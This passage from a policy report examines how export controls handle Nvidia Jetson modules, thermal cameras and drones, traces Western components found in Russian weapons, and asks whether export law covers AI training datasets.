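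Washington may have more influence over where those Chinese chips are made. Under the February 2025 text, a factory outside China that makes a chip with 16-nanometre or finer technology must presume that it needs a licence, unless the designer is on an approved or authorised list or the chip is within a transistor limit. That limit is usually 30 billion, but for chips without high-bandwidth memory it rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. Nvidia announced the Orin chip with 17 billion transistors, so a Chinese company could probably still have an equivalent made in Taiwan. A lower limit would make that harder, though China's own factories could take over some of the work.

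### Country-wide bans and customer checks

A government that can't identify a military chip by its speed can restrict where it goes or who buys it. The United States restricts exports of such chips to Russia. *Jetson AGX Thor Developer Kit*, a product page from the Shenzhen electronics seller Waveshare, offers the kit for $5,429 and lists places where Nvidia forbids its sale, including Russia, Belarus, Iran and North Korea. The terms also rule out military use.

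As with gears, manufacturers can't avoid a country-wide ban by designing products that fall just below a threshold, but the United States can impose such a ban on Russia far more easily than on China. China assembles a large share of the world's phones, laptops and cars, so banning every chip fast enough to guide a drone would stop much of the electronics trade, including American companies' own production.

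The ban also does not stop a willing reseller in a third country. Ukrainian intelligence found an Orin NX in the wreckage of a Russian cruise missile, and the module's markings suggest it was packaged in October 2025, long after the ban began. In a statement quoted in HotHardware's *NVIDIA Responds After AI Chip Found Inside Russian Stealth Missile*, Nvidia said that it sells these modules to students, developers and startups, that used ones are available through many resellers, and that it cannot track products after sale.

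The other option is to check customers, and the H200 rules show how demanding those checks can be. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case review of exports to China only for chips that score under 21,000 and meet a memory limit. The exporter must certify that the buyer will screen its remote users and that total shipments to China will not exceed half of those to American customers. An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment.

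Checks like these make sense for a data centre spending hundreds of millions of dollars, but they would be absurd for a student buying one module. Nvidia advertises Jetson kits for coursework on a back-to-school page. Any workable check would have to focus on quantity. A university laboratory needs five modules, while an army building 10,000 drones needs 10,000, and distributors can see who places large orders.

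A smuggler could split 10,000 modules into 200 orders of 50, but that would require many front companies or cooperative resellers, each of which would want a margin and could attract attention. If distributors recorded the serial numbers sold to each customer, investigators could trace a module from a wrecked missile to its first buyer. This would not require Nvidia to follow a used module through several owners, which it rightly says it cannot do. BIS introduced a similar rule for thermal cameras in 2009, requiring exporters to report customers and serial numbers twice a year for cameras it had just exempted from licensing.

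Such checks would raise the price of smuggled modules and perhaps reduce the number of American ones in foreign weapons, but they would not stop anyone from getting a drone that can follow a truck.

### Thermal cameras, an easier part to define

Officials can define a militarily sensitive thermal camera much more easily than a militarily sensitive processor. Almost no phone, laptop or television contains a thermal camera, and two numbers on the camera's data sheet indicate much of its military value.

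Most small thermal cameras are uncooled. Their sensor is an array of tiny elements that warm slightly when infrared radiation hits them, which changes their electrical resistance. Cooled cameras are more sensitive but bigger and more expensive. With either type, a sensor with more elements shows more detail. In a camera with a 40-degree field of view, a five-metre truck 500 metres away spans about four elements of a sensor that is 320 elements wide. On a sensor 640 elements wide, it spans about nine, which gives a detection model a much better chance of recognising it.

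The frame rate, in images per second (Hz), determines how well the camera shows movement. A truck driving across the picture at 72 kilometres an hour travels 2.2 metres between images at 9 Hz, but 0.67 metres at 30 Hz. At 9 Hz, a drone could probably still follow the truck along a straight road, but it would be much more likely to lose track of it during a sharp turn or a gust of wind.

American rules separate fast thermal cameras from "slow video" ones at 9 Hz, or nine images a second. That is enough for a firefighter looking for a person in a smoky room or an electrician looking for an overheating cable, so the limit separates some civilian users from most military ones. No limit on processors could separate them as well.

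The weakness of the 9 Hz line is that a slow camera may have the same sensor as a fast one. To address this, BIS introduced a licence requirement for software that can raise a camera's frame rate above 9 Hz (Federal Register, 2009). A foreign engineer can still write such software, but the rule covers the easiest route, which is getting it from the manufacturer. China's rules on robot joints have no explicit equivalent for software that lifts a torque limit.

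The 2009 rule also eased exports of faster cameras. Until then, American companies needed a licence to export these cameras anywhere except Canada. BIS removed the requirement for 36 other countries, including most of Europe, Japan and South Korea, if the camera had no more than 111,000 elements and a frame rate of 60 Hz or less. The element limit is just above the 110,592 elements in a common sensor format, 384 by 288. Cameras that a buyer would build into another civilian product were not eligible, because BIS could not judge the risk without knowing what the product was.

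BIS became stricter in other respects. It began requiring a licence whenever the exporter knew the camera was for a military user outside Canada. It also extended American control to foreign-made military equipment containing one of these cameras, however small the share of US content. A European company that put an American sensor in a gun sight now needed American permission to sell the sight abroad, which gave it a reason to buy from a non-American supplier.

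### What the controls did to American sales

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) announced the easing as a way to help American manufacturers compete with foreign ones in their main markets. The bureau's *Critical Technology Assessment* (2012), which surveyed 45 American makers and sellers of night-vision equipment, found that exports of dual-use night-vision components and equipment rose 61 percent, from 310,389 units in 2007 to 498,406 in 2010. Sales of uncooled thermal cameras jumped between 2009 and 2010, right after the rule took effect.

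The evidence that the new rule increased sales is weak. Sales of uncooled cameras also jumped inside the United States, where no company had ever needed an export licence, so other factors must have been involved, presumably including the recovery from the 2009 recession. The easing may still have added to the increase abroad. Measuring its effect would require comparing growth in the 36 countries with growth in countries where the licence requirement remained. In its survey, the bureau did not identify a cause for the fluctuations in sales, but suggested recession, competition, export controls and unpredictable military orders as likely causes.

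The survey found that more than half of the American companies making uncooled cameras bought some sensor components from abroad. Foreign sensors were available in every size range, including from countries outside the Wassenaar Arrangement such as China, India and Israel. The bureau also concluded that the size of an uncooled sensor was "not an indication of military application", which undermines its own limit of 111,000 elements. It thought that weapon mounts, stabilisation software and special packaging were better signs of military use. That may be true of finished gun sights, but these signs are less helpful for a bare camera module that a drone maker can screw onto a drone.

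By 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was blaming the controls more directly. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Removes, Adds Controls for Cameras, Systems, Components Exports* (2024) reports its view that such cameras were widely available abroad, including from China, and that the controls had hurt American exports and increased foreign competition. BIS's *Revision of License Requirements of Certain Cameras, Systems, or Related Components* dropped the licence requirement for military users in close allied countries. Until then, even a 9 Hz camera for an allied army could need a licence. That requirement had no security benefit, and its paperwork must have sent some customers to other suppliers.

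Chinese manufacturers such as Guide Infrared and Raytron grew while these controls were in force. The controls probably helped them, much as the ban on Intel processors helped Chinese chip designers. A Chinese factory that could not easily buy a fast American camera had to buy a Chinese one, and a distributor in Brazil or the Gulf could buy Chinese cameras to avoid American paperwork.

But these companies had other advantages. The Chinese army and police would have wanted a domestic supplier regardless of American policy. Chinese manufacturers have also undercut foreign ones in drones and solar panels, which American export controls can hardly explain. The covid pandemic created a sudden demand for cameras that could screen crowds for fever.

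Comparing sales of slow and fast thermal cameras could help separate the effect of export controls from that of costs and home demand. American companies could sell slow cameras to civilian buyers with few restrictions, so if controls were the main reason for China's growth, Chinese companies should have gained much more ground in fast cameras. Similar gains in both would point to costs and home demand. A second test is to compare American and European makers, since EU rules let European companies ship most dual-use goods to several allied countries without individual licences. If European makers lost as much ground to Chinese rivals as American ones did, the American rules were probably not decisive. Both tests need sales figures by frame rate and country, which companies rarely publish. Until someone makes these comparisons, how much controls contributed to China's growth remains unknown.

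### The American drone rules of 2026

In 2026 BIS had to decide how to treat complete drones, which combine an airframe that anyone can buy with parts that may be sensitive. Until January, American rules required a licence to export a drone to most countries if it could fly beyond its operator's sight for at least an hour, or if it could fly for 30 minutes and cope with gusts of 46.3 kilometres an hour. Drones in the 30-to-60-minute class could be exported without a licence only to Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom.

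The interim rule in the Federal Register (2026), effective on 20 January, let companies export drones that fly for less than an hour to most Wassenaar members without a licence. BIS said one reason was that these drones are widely available abroad. The rule also made some long-range cargo drones and crop sprayers eligible for a licence exception when exported to close partners, as long as the aircraft could not carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. BIS expected the whole rule to save only 30 licence applications a year, about one in a thousand of those it handles. American companies were evidently exporting few such drones under licence, so the controls had little trade left to restrict.

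The final rule, effective 13 August, went much further. It raised the endurance threshold for national security controls from 30 minutes to three hours and stopped considering wind (Bureau of Industry and Security [BIS], 2026). According to DLA Piper's *Two US drone actions reshape export controls and import tariffs* (2026), BIS reasoned that universities openly teach and open-source communities share the know-how behind drones that fly for an hour or more, so the old controls burdened American companies without keeping the technology from anyone.

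In December 2025, an American manufacturer needed a licence to sell to Japan or Brazil a survey drone that could fly for 45 minutes in strong wind and carried an ordinary camera. The licence requirement ended in January 2026 for Japan, a Wassenaar member, and in August for civilian buyers in Brazil. According to WSGR, an American law firm, the basic licence requirement for drones in this class remains only for Belarus, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Syria, Russia and the sanctioned regions of Ukraine.

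Steptoe, another law firm, explains that BIS kept the strict national security controls on drones of any endurance that contain listed thermal cameras, lasers, or navigation equipment with controlled accelerometers or gyroscopes. Accelerometers and gyroscopes measure acceleration and rotation, which lets a drone estimate its position when jamming blocks satellite signals. The 45-minute drone generally needs a licence for every country except Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom if it carries a listed thermal camera, unless an exception applies. A 9 Hz camera falls under a different entry, so it presumably would not trigger the stricter control.

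BIS said it worried that adversaries would buy cheap drones for their "easily-removable payloads". Guarding against this is sensible, but China did not take a similar precaution when it exempted humanoids that may contain the same strong joints as its controlled robot dogs.

It is harder to reconcile with what BIS said about cameras in 2024. If China makes comparable cameras, an American licence requirement will not keep thermal drones from a foreign army. China also requires licences for some infrared drone cameras, but these requirements restrict only the buyers that Beijing wants to refuse. The American control makes more sense as a way to keep American sensors out of hostile weapons, or to protect a lead in the best sensors.

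The sensors and equipment that trigger the stricter control do not include processors. A drone with an Orin NX and an ordinary daylight camera can follow a vehicle by itself, yet BIS treats it like any other drone that flies for less than three hours. So many civilian products contain comparable chips that it is difficult to see where the bureau could have drawn a line.

The August rule also tightened some controls. According to WSGR, BIS moved many simple drones that were previously unlisted or barely controlled into the main drone entry and applied restrictions on military users to that entry. A company selling one to China must now check that the buyer is not military and will not use it for military purposes. Arnold & Porter's *BIS Issues Final Rule Easing Drone Export Controls* (2026) adds that a drone can fall under the stricter rules for military goods if its maker gives it military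 features that a commercial product would not normally have.

On the same day, President Trump announced tariffs on imported drones, including a 100 percent duty on those with thermal imagers, with lower rates for qualifying products from several allies. The tariffs protect American manufacturers in their home market, and the export rule helps them sell abroad. An American company can now sell a drone with a capable processor and a two-hour flight time to a civilian buyer in Shenzhen without a licence. If that buyer later passes it to the army, BIS has little chance of finding out because it rarely visits buyers in China.

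## Western electronics in Russian weapons: recovered parts and trade records

Russia is the hardest test so far of whether governments can control cheap electronics. Since 2022, the United States and its allies have restricted sales to Russia of chips and small computers that perform far below the American thresholds for AI chips. Investigators keep finding these parts in Russian missiles and drones, but trade records suggest that Russia gets fewer of them than before the war and pays more for some.

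### Which electronics need a licence for Russia

Every item on the US control list has needed a licence for export to Russia since April 2022, according to the law firm BakerHostetler's summary, *Current State Of US Export Controls* (2025). That includes edge processors, which American companies can sell to most other countries without a licence. HotHardware's statement that US rules do not typically bar sales of such hardware to startups and hobbyists therefore does not apply to Russia.

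BIS restricts goods outside the control list by customs code. Its main list of industrial and commercial goods has more than 2,600 entries, and a product with a listed code needs a licence even if the official description does not fit it. Any American item, even a washer, needs a licence if it is going to the Russian military. Special versions of the foreign direct product rule extend the controls to many goods made abroad with American technology.

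Companies and customs officers cannot scrutinise thousands of products equally, so the United States, the EU, Britain and Japan agreed on a shorter list of goods that Russia most wants for its weapons. The version in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Common High Priority Items List (CHPL)* (2024) has 50 customs codes.

| Tier | Examples | Reason for the tier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | processors, memory chips, amplifiers | critical to guided weapons; Russia cannot make them and few others do |
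| 2 | wireless and satellite navigation equipment, capacitors | Russia may make some but prefers Western ones |
| 3.A | small computers, digital cameras, transistors | more countries supply them |
| 3.B | ball bearings, optical sights | mechanical and other weapon parts |
| 4.A | chipmaking and electronic test equipment | needed to make and check electronics |
| 4.B | computer-controlled machine tools | needed to make precise metal parts |

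Hayes (2025), in *Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine*, a report for the International Institute for Strategic Studies, explains that the list shows suppliers where to take most care and that other rules already cover the goods on it. The list itself does not require a licence. It seems to include the right goods. Conflict Armament Research (CAR), a British group that documents weapons in war zones and supplied the report's data, compared the list with parts from a Russian cruise missile, a North Korean ballistic missile and Shahed-type drones. Less than 10 percent of the parts were not on the list.

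Customs codes do not distinguish missile parts from car parts. The code for processors covers washing-machine controllers as well as AI chips, so a company that follows a list of such codes has to check many harmless customers.

### Nvidia modules in drones and a missile

The Lancet is a small Russian attack drone that circles over an area and then dives into its target. In March 2023 Ukrainian specialists took apart a captured one, and an activist, Pavlo Kashchuk, posted photographs on Facebook. According to Sundries' *Russian kamikaze drone “Lancet” equipped with NVIDIA Jetson TX2 computer*, the drone contained a Jetson TX2, an older Nvidia module, and a chip from Xilinx, another American brand. In *Russian Lancet-3 Kamikaze Drone Filled with Foreign Parts*, an analysis for the Institute for Science and International Security, Faragasso identified the same module from published images.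 Both accounts appear to rely on the same teardown, so they are not independent evidence.

In March 2026, Ukrainian military intelligence also reported modules based on Nvidia's Jetson in the Lancet (Hubina, 2026, *Ukrainian intelligence agency reveals inner components of Russian Lancet and Scalpel drones*). Faragasso writes that the module lets the drone seek and track targets autonomously, but the agency said that an operator guides the Lancet in real time and that Russia is still trying to add autonomous guidance.

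Nvidia's public position was general at first. In May 2024 it called its products "general purpose platforms" and said it requires customers to obey American export rules, including limits on end use (NVIDIA, 2024).

The V2U is a newer attack drone that Russia has used near the Ukrainian city of Sumy. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence reported that its main computer was a Jetson Orin inside a small Chinese-made PC, according to iHLS's *Ukrainian Intelligence Uncovers Use of Western Tech in Russian Attack UAV*. iHLS puts the module's price at $249. The drone seems to use the processor to navigate by comparing camera images with stored pictures of the ground. Defence Blog's *Ukraine finds NVIDIA, Sony parts in Russian AI-powered drone* reports that the agency found China supplied most of the other parts, including the engine and the optics.

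That June the agency's public database listed another Nvidia computer, found in a version of the Geran-2, Russia's variant of the Iranian Shahed drone. The entry, War & Sanctions' *Shahed-136 (GERAN-2) MS001* (2025), identifies the computer as an Orin Nano Developer Kit. Developer kits are retail products for students and engineers, so somebody may have bought it from a shop. According to Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin*, Nvidia said that the modules are not available in Russia and that it would cut off any distributor it found violating American export controls.

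On 12 August 2026 the agency announced that it had found a Jetson Orin in the S-71M Monochrome, a new Russian cruise missile. HotHardware matches the markings to the Orin NX 16GB. The agency said only that the module "may indicate" the use of AI in the missile. Some press accounts claimed more than the evidence supports. ArmyInform's *Nvidia Jetson Microcomputer Found in Russia's New Monokhrom Missile* (2026) counts 35 identified components in the missile, but Levytska's *Ukrainian intelligence identifies AI module in new Russian missile* (2026) says they came from samples of Russian weapons generally. Levytska is probably right, because the components include homing parts of the Kinzhal, a different missile.

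Accounts also disagree about the module's age. HotHardware reports that its markings date the packaging to October 2025, while Dovhaniuk's *A microcomputer was discovered in the new Russian Monochrome missile* cites the agency's database for a manufacture date of March 2025. The dates may refer to different stages of production, or one may be a mistake. Either way, the module was made after the war began. Nvidia closed its Russian offices and stopped direct sales there in 2022, and OODA Loop's *Ukraine says Nvidia Jetson gear found in Russian S-71M missile* notes that this model came out a year later.

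Nvidia's reply this time emphasized second-hand sales, which it said it could not track. The dates make that explanation less likely here, though used modules may well reach Russia. If the October 2025 date is correct, the module went from packaging to a missile's wreckage in about ten months at most, which left a first owner little time to use and sell it. Someone may instead have resold it unused, which would be easier to investigate because the original distributor should have a recent record of the sale.

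### What a recovered part can prove

A genuine module with a date on it proves that the controls failed at least once after that date, but it is much weaker evidence of how many modules got through. If only one S-71M in twenty carried a Jetson, the first wreck investigators examined would have had a 5 percent chance of containing one. A find in the first wreck would therefore suggest that the module is fairly common in that missile. The total number of modules would still be unknown, because Russia might have built ten of these missiles or a thousand. If investigators had already searched many wrecks without finding a module, a single find would not even suggest that the module is common.

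A part's brand is weak evidence of the route it took, since a module with an American brand may never have been in the United States. Stephen Bryen, a former US defence official, wrote in Asia Times that contractors assemble the Jetson TX2 in Huizhou, China, and in Taiwan, around a chip made in Taiwan. Some parts are also fakes, and CAR has confirmed this with the companies whose brands they carry.

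Conflict Armament Research (CAR) has recorded well over 12,000 components from Russian, Iranian and North Korean weapons since February 2022. In a sample of 3,211 parts from Russian weapons, Russian companies had made about 36 percent of the parts in missiles but only 7 percent of those in drones. In Shahed-type drones, all but 15 of more than 1,400 identifiable parts were foreign. One Shahed that fell in April 2023 contained a Chinese converter made that January, so some suppliers can deliver within three months.

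Production dates can also show whether foreign parts came from old stocks. In a Kh-69 cruise missile that Russia built in the spring of 2024, Russian factories had made 29 percent of the parts dated 2021 but 90 percent of those dated 2023. Russia had apparently replaced many foreign parts with its own. This evidence comes from only one missile, and it probably exaggerates the change. A foreign part that passes through several traders takes longer to reach the factory, so the newest parts in any missile will tend to be Russian.

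American brands have a large share in every count, but the size depends on the method. CAR found them on a third of all parts in Russian missiles and drones. Gerut (2026) reports in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* that a Ukrainian government analysis of 2,797 parts put the share at 72 percent. The Ukrainian figure is higher partly because it leaves out Russian-made parts.

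The parts are so numerous that investigators can examine only a small fraction. In *Over 100,000 Foreign-Made Components Found in the Drones and Missiles* (2025), a statement from his office, President Zelenskyy gave that total for the 549 weapons Russia launched on the night of 5 October 2025, which works out at about 180 foreign parts per weapon. The total must be an estimate from earlier teardowns, since nobody could have counted the parts in a day.

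### How much Russia imports

Trade records give a better idea of quantity, but the main studies disagree. The KSE Institute, part of the Kyiv School of Economics, analysed individual Russian transactions for a study published in January 2024. Russia imported more than $22 billion worth of components critical to its military industry in the first ten months of 2023, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Challenges of export controls enforcement* (2024). It also reports that imports of the narrower group that the allies call battlefield goods fell steeply after the invasion, but by 2023 were only 10 percent below their pre-sanctions level. *Using the financial system to enforce export controls* (2024), a working paper from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, also found that imports had recovered almost to their old level, with goods arriving through mainland China, Hong Kong,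 Turkey and the United Arab Emirates.

Two years later, the KSE Institute's *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026), a quarterly series that began in April, reported a much larger fall. It adds up what other countries say they export to Russia under the 50 priority codes. Imports dropped to well under half their previous average straight after the invasion. They began to recover in late 2022, when China sold more, but their total value was still down by more than half for an extended period. China now supplies about 75 percent of them, up from 25 to 30 percent before the war.

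Much of the disagreement probably comes from the data. Russia stopped publishing detailed customs statistics in 2022, and unofficial records have become less complete since 2023. The tracker therefore depends on data from the sellers' governments, some of which prefer not to publicize this trade. The United Arab Emirates, which supplied roughly 5 percent of the goods in 2023, publishes no product-level figures, and Kazakhstan's figures end in February 2024. Risinger and colleagues acknowledge that their method undercounts, and their preliminary comparison with Russian records suggests that China and Hong Kong are important sources of the difference.

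If imports were worth 100 before the war and are really worth 90 now, but the tracker records only 45, it would be missing half of the current trade. That is possible but seems high, especially as the studies cover different years and slightly different lists. The true fall is probably between a tenth and a little over a half.

The number of items may have fallen more than their value. If Russia pays a third more for each item, a 10 percent fall in spending means about 32 percent fewer items. The tracker's July edition, Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026), in *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, calculates a price premium for each type of good:

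price premium = (price Russia pays ÷ price other buyers pay) − 1

In 2025 Russia paid Chinese sellers about four times what their other customers paid, a premium of 300 percent. Across all its suppliers, Russia's premium over world prices was below 50 percent for most of the war and seems to have shrunk in recent months. These figures can both be right if Chinese sellers charge their other customers less than the world price. For example, if a Chinese part costs Russia $40, China's other customers $10 and the average buyer worldwide $30, Russia pays 300 percent more than China's other customers but only 33 percent more than the world price.

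The 300 percent figure is a poor guide to the price of smuggled processors. It is an average over very different goods, and the premium Russia pays China is smallest for the top two tiers, which include chips. Russia was already paying China a premium in 2021. A single customs code can cover both cheap and expensive products, so the average price would rise if Russian factories started buying better parts, even without any markup. Risinger and Hilgenstock make no claim about what caused the premiums.

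According to trade records, Hong Kong took over much of the processor trade that coalition countries gave up, which may mean that traders there re-export Western chips. But Hong Kong has not fully replaced the old suppliers of top-tier goods. The Netherlands alone sold Russia about $20 million of these goods a month in 2021, and $63 million in December of that year, apparently because Russia was stockpiling before the invasion. Hong Kong's monthly sales have hardly matched the usual Dutch level. It seems that Russia can still get Western chips, but not as many as it wants.

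### Following the parts back to distributors

CAR sent manufacturers more than 1,500 requests to trace recovered parts between February 2022 and April 2025. Many of the supply chains led back to a few large distributors. Many of the chains dating from after the invasion began in or passed through China or Hong Kong. CAR found no evidence that manufacturers had sold directly to Russia after the invasion or had known of the parts' military use. Most of the intermediaries were ordinary traders seeking a profit, with no direct link to the Russian, Iranian or North Korean authorities.

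Nobody has published a comparable trace for a Jetson module. According to UNN's *Chessmen are being assembled*, Ukraine has sanctioned a Russian company that reportedly bought Nvidia products through an intermediary in Uzbekistan, and the same list includes companies with ties to the Lancet's manufacturer. The products could have been ordinary graphics cards, so the report does not show how the Lancet got its processor.

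TechSpot's *Russia field-testing new AI drone powered by Nvidia* cites an estimate by unnamed US investigators that $17 million worth of Nvidia hardware reached Russia through grey-market routes in 2023. The figure is hard to check, but it gives a sense of how little money is involved. A tenth of that sum would buy nearly 7,000 kits at $249 each.

Because so many supply chains pass through a few distributors, these companies are the obvious place to look for suspicious buyers. In September 2023 Matthew Axelrod, then head of export enforcement at BIS, asked sellers to get a written statement of the end use from anyone ordering priority goods (Axelrod (2023), in *Remarks as Prepared for Delivery*). He also warned about customers that began ordering such goods only after the invasion, such as a beauty salon that suddenly imports microelectronics. Some companies cancelled orders after BIS alerted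 them to particular customers, but this helps only modestly because the buyer may get the same part from another seller.

Faragasso wants manufacturers to go further: to sell critical parts directly and stop exporting some of them to China. Direct sales would let one compliance office see every order. Nvidia could reasonably sell directly to customers who order a hundred modules, but hardly to every student who wants one. An export ban would be harder to carry out for a product that contractors assemble in China, and it would cut off many civilian robot makers to stop a few resellers.

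Hayes proposes a broader end-use control that would require a seller to get a licence for any item, listed or not, if the seller had reason to suspect a prohibited use. This would close a gap in British rules, where end-use controls apply only to unlisted goods and only when the exporter knows of the use or the government has informed it. The broader control would not affect parts from countries outside the coalition, as Hayes concedes, and most of the V2U's parts come from China.

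### Serial numbers, penalties and banks

Many of the components in Russian weapons are too cheap for their makers to number individually. One European manufacturer told CAR that this was one reason it could not control the supply chain of a relay. Computer modules are easier to number, and tracing several could show whether Russia relies on used ones.

Suppose investigators recover ten modules. If distributors sold all ten to one trading company, that company is almost certainly diverting them. If the first buyers were ten universities and hobbyists in different countries, Russia is probably collecting used modules. Tracing would do little to stop that, but hobbyists sell their old modules one or two at a time, so an army that needs thousands of identical ones would get them slowly.

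Penalties work best against companies with something to lose. In February 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) fined Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking equipment, $252 million for illegally shipping $126 million of equipment to China. A small trader abroad can ignore such a fine or close the business. When US prosecutors charged three people in 2023 over electronics for Russian drones, only one, a Brooklyn resident, had been arrested, according to BIS's *Brooklyn Resident and Two Russian Nationals Charged with Exporting Dual-Use Electronics* (2023). Liability also often depends on what a seller knew, as a June 2026 letter released by the Senate Banking Committee explains, and a reseller three sales removed from the manufacturer can plausibly claim to have known little.

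Governments weaken their sanctions when they fail to coordinate them. CAR found that a Russian maker of oscillators, under American and EU sanctions, was still importing parts through a company in China. The United States had sanctioned that company too, but as of September 2025 the EU had not.

Threatening banks may be more effective than pursuing traders. India's monthly sales to Russia of tier 3.A goods, which include cameras and small computers, rose from $10 million or less in 2023 to $137 million in August 2024. A senior US Treasury official had reportedly warned Indian banks in July about financing sensitive trade with Russia, and sales fell to $7 million in September. One month's trade can depend on a few large orders, but a 95 percent drop so soon after the warning is unlikely to be a coincidence. Banks with American business could lose far more than they would earn from these payments,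 and they can refuse a customer without knowing where a particular module is. The threat is presumably weaker against small banks that do no business in dollars.

### Why data-centre chips are easier to police

Data-centre chips also reach prohibited buyers. Gerut reports that prosecutors in Florida described a scheme that sent 400 Nvidia A100 chips to China through Thailand and Malaysia. But the sums involved give sellers a reason to investigate. In another case, prosecutors allege that in October 2023 three people ordered 750 servers, most with controlled chips, for $170 million and falsely named buyers in Thailand. One company's compliance checks stopped the deal, and an attempt to order 500 more servers also failed.

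The table compares those servers with the $249 Jetson, assuming that a proper customer check costs $500.

| | Server in the alleged order | Jetson kit |
|---|---|---|
| Average price | about $227,000 | $249 |
| Cost of the check as a share of the price | 0.2% | about 200% |
| Units for $1 million | 4 | about 4,000 |

Spread over an order of 100 kits, the same check would add only 2 percent to the price.

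Nvidia also has leverage over data-centre customers because it refuses to service or support diverted systems, and an operator that has spent millions on servers may need that help for years. A missile maker does not need long-term support, because the module only has to work for a single flight.

More inspectors would help with both kinds of product. In 2023 BIS had 11 export control officers abroad. According to Gerut, the Trump administration wants to double the number of people working on export controls, and has requested 1,077 posts and a budget of $450 million for the 2027 fiscal year. Officers can visit a data centre and count the servers, but Jetson modules have too many owners to visit, so for these the new staff would be more useful examining distributors' sales records.

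## Datasets in export control law

Ukrainian investigators could identify the Nvidia modules in Russian weapons by their markings, but the data used to train a weapon's software leaves no comparable trace in the wreckage. Even if a government caught a company sending such data abroad, it would have to show that the law covers it. The main control lists do not appear to have an entry for training datasets, so whether a dataset needs a licence usually depends on its connection to a listed item.

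### The legal tests

Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI explains how existing rules might apply to AI. Control lists have separate entries for software and for technology, which here means know-how. A dataset could conceivably fall under either, but technology is the more natural category because the Wassenaar lists define software as programs, and a dataset such as a folder of images is not a program.

Software that isn't named in any control-list entry can still need a licence if its maker "specially designed or modified" it for the development, production or use of a controlled item. Brockmann notes that some countries interpret these words more strictly than others.

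Wassenaar defines technology as specific information needed to develop, produce or use a product. It can be blueprints, formulae, tables or models, and Brockmann thinks it could conceivably include training data. But the control applies only to "required" technology, which Wassenaar defines as the portion "peculiarly responsible" for a controlled item reaching the performance or functions described in the list.

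Few datasets would pass that test for dual-use items. The American list controls thermal cameras partly by frame rate and sensor size. A hundred thousand labelled pictures of tanks would help a drone recognise tanks without changing its camera's frame rate or sensor size. The camera entry has no threshold for recognising objects, so it provides no basis for controlling the pictures.

Military lists, by contrast, often cover equipment by its purpose instead of a measured value. The seeker that guides a missile is on such a list, and one of its functions may be to recognise tanks. An exporter could estimate how much a dataset contributes to that function by training the seeker's model with and without it. If the model recognises 45 percent of tanks after training on ordinary images, and 85 percent after its developers add a set of labelled tank images, that set is plainly responsible for the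 improvement. But if the developers have two such sets, and either one gets the model to 85 percent, removing one changes nothing, so neither looks responsible even though the seeker needs one of them. Brockmann wants governments to publish guidance on when data meets these tests, which would help in cases like this.

Export control law has two general exemptions. The first covers information in the public domain, which anyone can get and pass on, and which usually needs no licence. A free download can qualify even if its owner keeps the copyright, but a dataset sold only to approved customers does not. The second covers basic scientific research, which seeks new knowledge of fundamental principles rather than a practical result. A university dataset of robots folding towels may not qualify, because the research presumably has a practical aim.

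A dataset that no list entry covers might still fall under a catch-all control. The usual international version of that control would not stop a sale of tank images to China's army for conventional weapons, because China is under no United Nations arms embargo, though some national rules might.

### Four datasets

The table applies the usual international tests to four kinds of data. The results could differ for some of them under China's new robot rules.

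| Dataset | Connection to a listed item | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Published household robot demonstrations | none, in most cases | no licence, and publication would exempt them anyway |
| Labelled infrared images of armoured vehicles | strong if someone made them for a listed weapon, otherwise unclear | licence if made for a weapon, otherwise uncertain |
| A drone maker's flight logs | depends on what the drone can do | licence only if they help a drone reach controlled performance |
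| Unlabelled street video | none | no licence unless a catch-all applies |

A Beijing government list of datasets that organisations want suggests what robot demonstrations contain. One request, for data to train humanoids for warehouses and other settings, covers camera video, written task instructions, movement paths and the robot's state. Another also includes the robot's mechanical dimensions and structure. If the data is unpublished and the robot is controlled, these design details may count as technology in the traditional sense, however the law treats the video. A company that bundled them with the video might then need a licence for the whole package.

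Infrared images of armoured vehicles are probably controlled technology if a missile maker commissions them for a seeker. If a university posts the same images online for anyone to use, the public-domain exemption applies. The case is harder if a company sells them privately to several customers. Software that recognises tanks has few civilian uses, though war-crimes investigators might want it for sorting footage. A licensing officer would probably want to control the images, but the "required" test can only be met in relation to a specific listed item, and the company may not have had one in mind.

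A drone's flight log typically records its position, speed, motor commands and battery current many times a second. Since August 2026 the main American control threshold for drones has been a flight time of three hours. Logs from a drone that flies for five hours could show a rival engineer how its autopilot saves energy, so some of them may count as required technology. Logs from a 40-minute camera drone normally would not, but if the camera drone often flew under jamming, an army might value its logs more, because they could help train a model to navigate without satellite signals. The control list could therefore miss logs that are more sensitive than the ones it covers.

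A model trained on unlabelled street video learns what cars, people and buildings look like, which is useful to almost anyone who makes a machine with a camera. Brockmann accepts that controls cannot cover all widely applicable data without seriously disrupting AI development and trade. A seller of such video would need a licence only if a catch-all control applied, for example because the buyer had mentioned targeting software for an army under embargo.

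### Labels as evidence of purpose

Labels can show what a dataset is for, because someone chose them to teach the model a particular task. An object labelled "T-72, rear, engine running" suggests a military use, while one labelled "vehicle" could be meant for a car park system. Brockmann argues that officials can use such signs of intention to judge whether the data enables a controlled item. Many arms producers label their own data or commission a proprietary set, so there should often be a contract and written instructions for the labellers, which may be better evidence than the images.

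However, a seller can separate the labels from the images. An uncompressed thermal image from a 640-by-512-element sensor takes up about 0.66 megabytes at two bytes per element, so 100,000 images take up about 66 gigabytes. If each image shows three vehicles and each label takes up 40 bytes, the labels total only 12 megabytes, which fits in an email. The seller could ship the images as ordinary thermal footage and send the labels later, or let the buyer hire its own labellers.

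Labels are also becoming a weaker test. Some models learn from large amounts of unlabelled data, as Brockmann notes, and existing models can do much of the labelling. A buyer with plenty of unlabelled video of military roads might need people to check only a small sample. A control based on labels would cover companies that do specialised work for arms makers, but it would do little to stop a competent army from preparing its own data.

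### The American control on geospatial software

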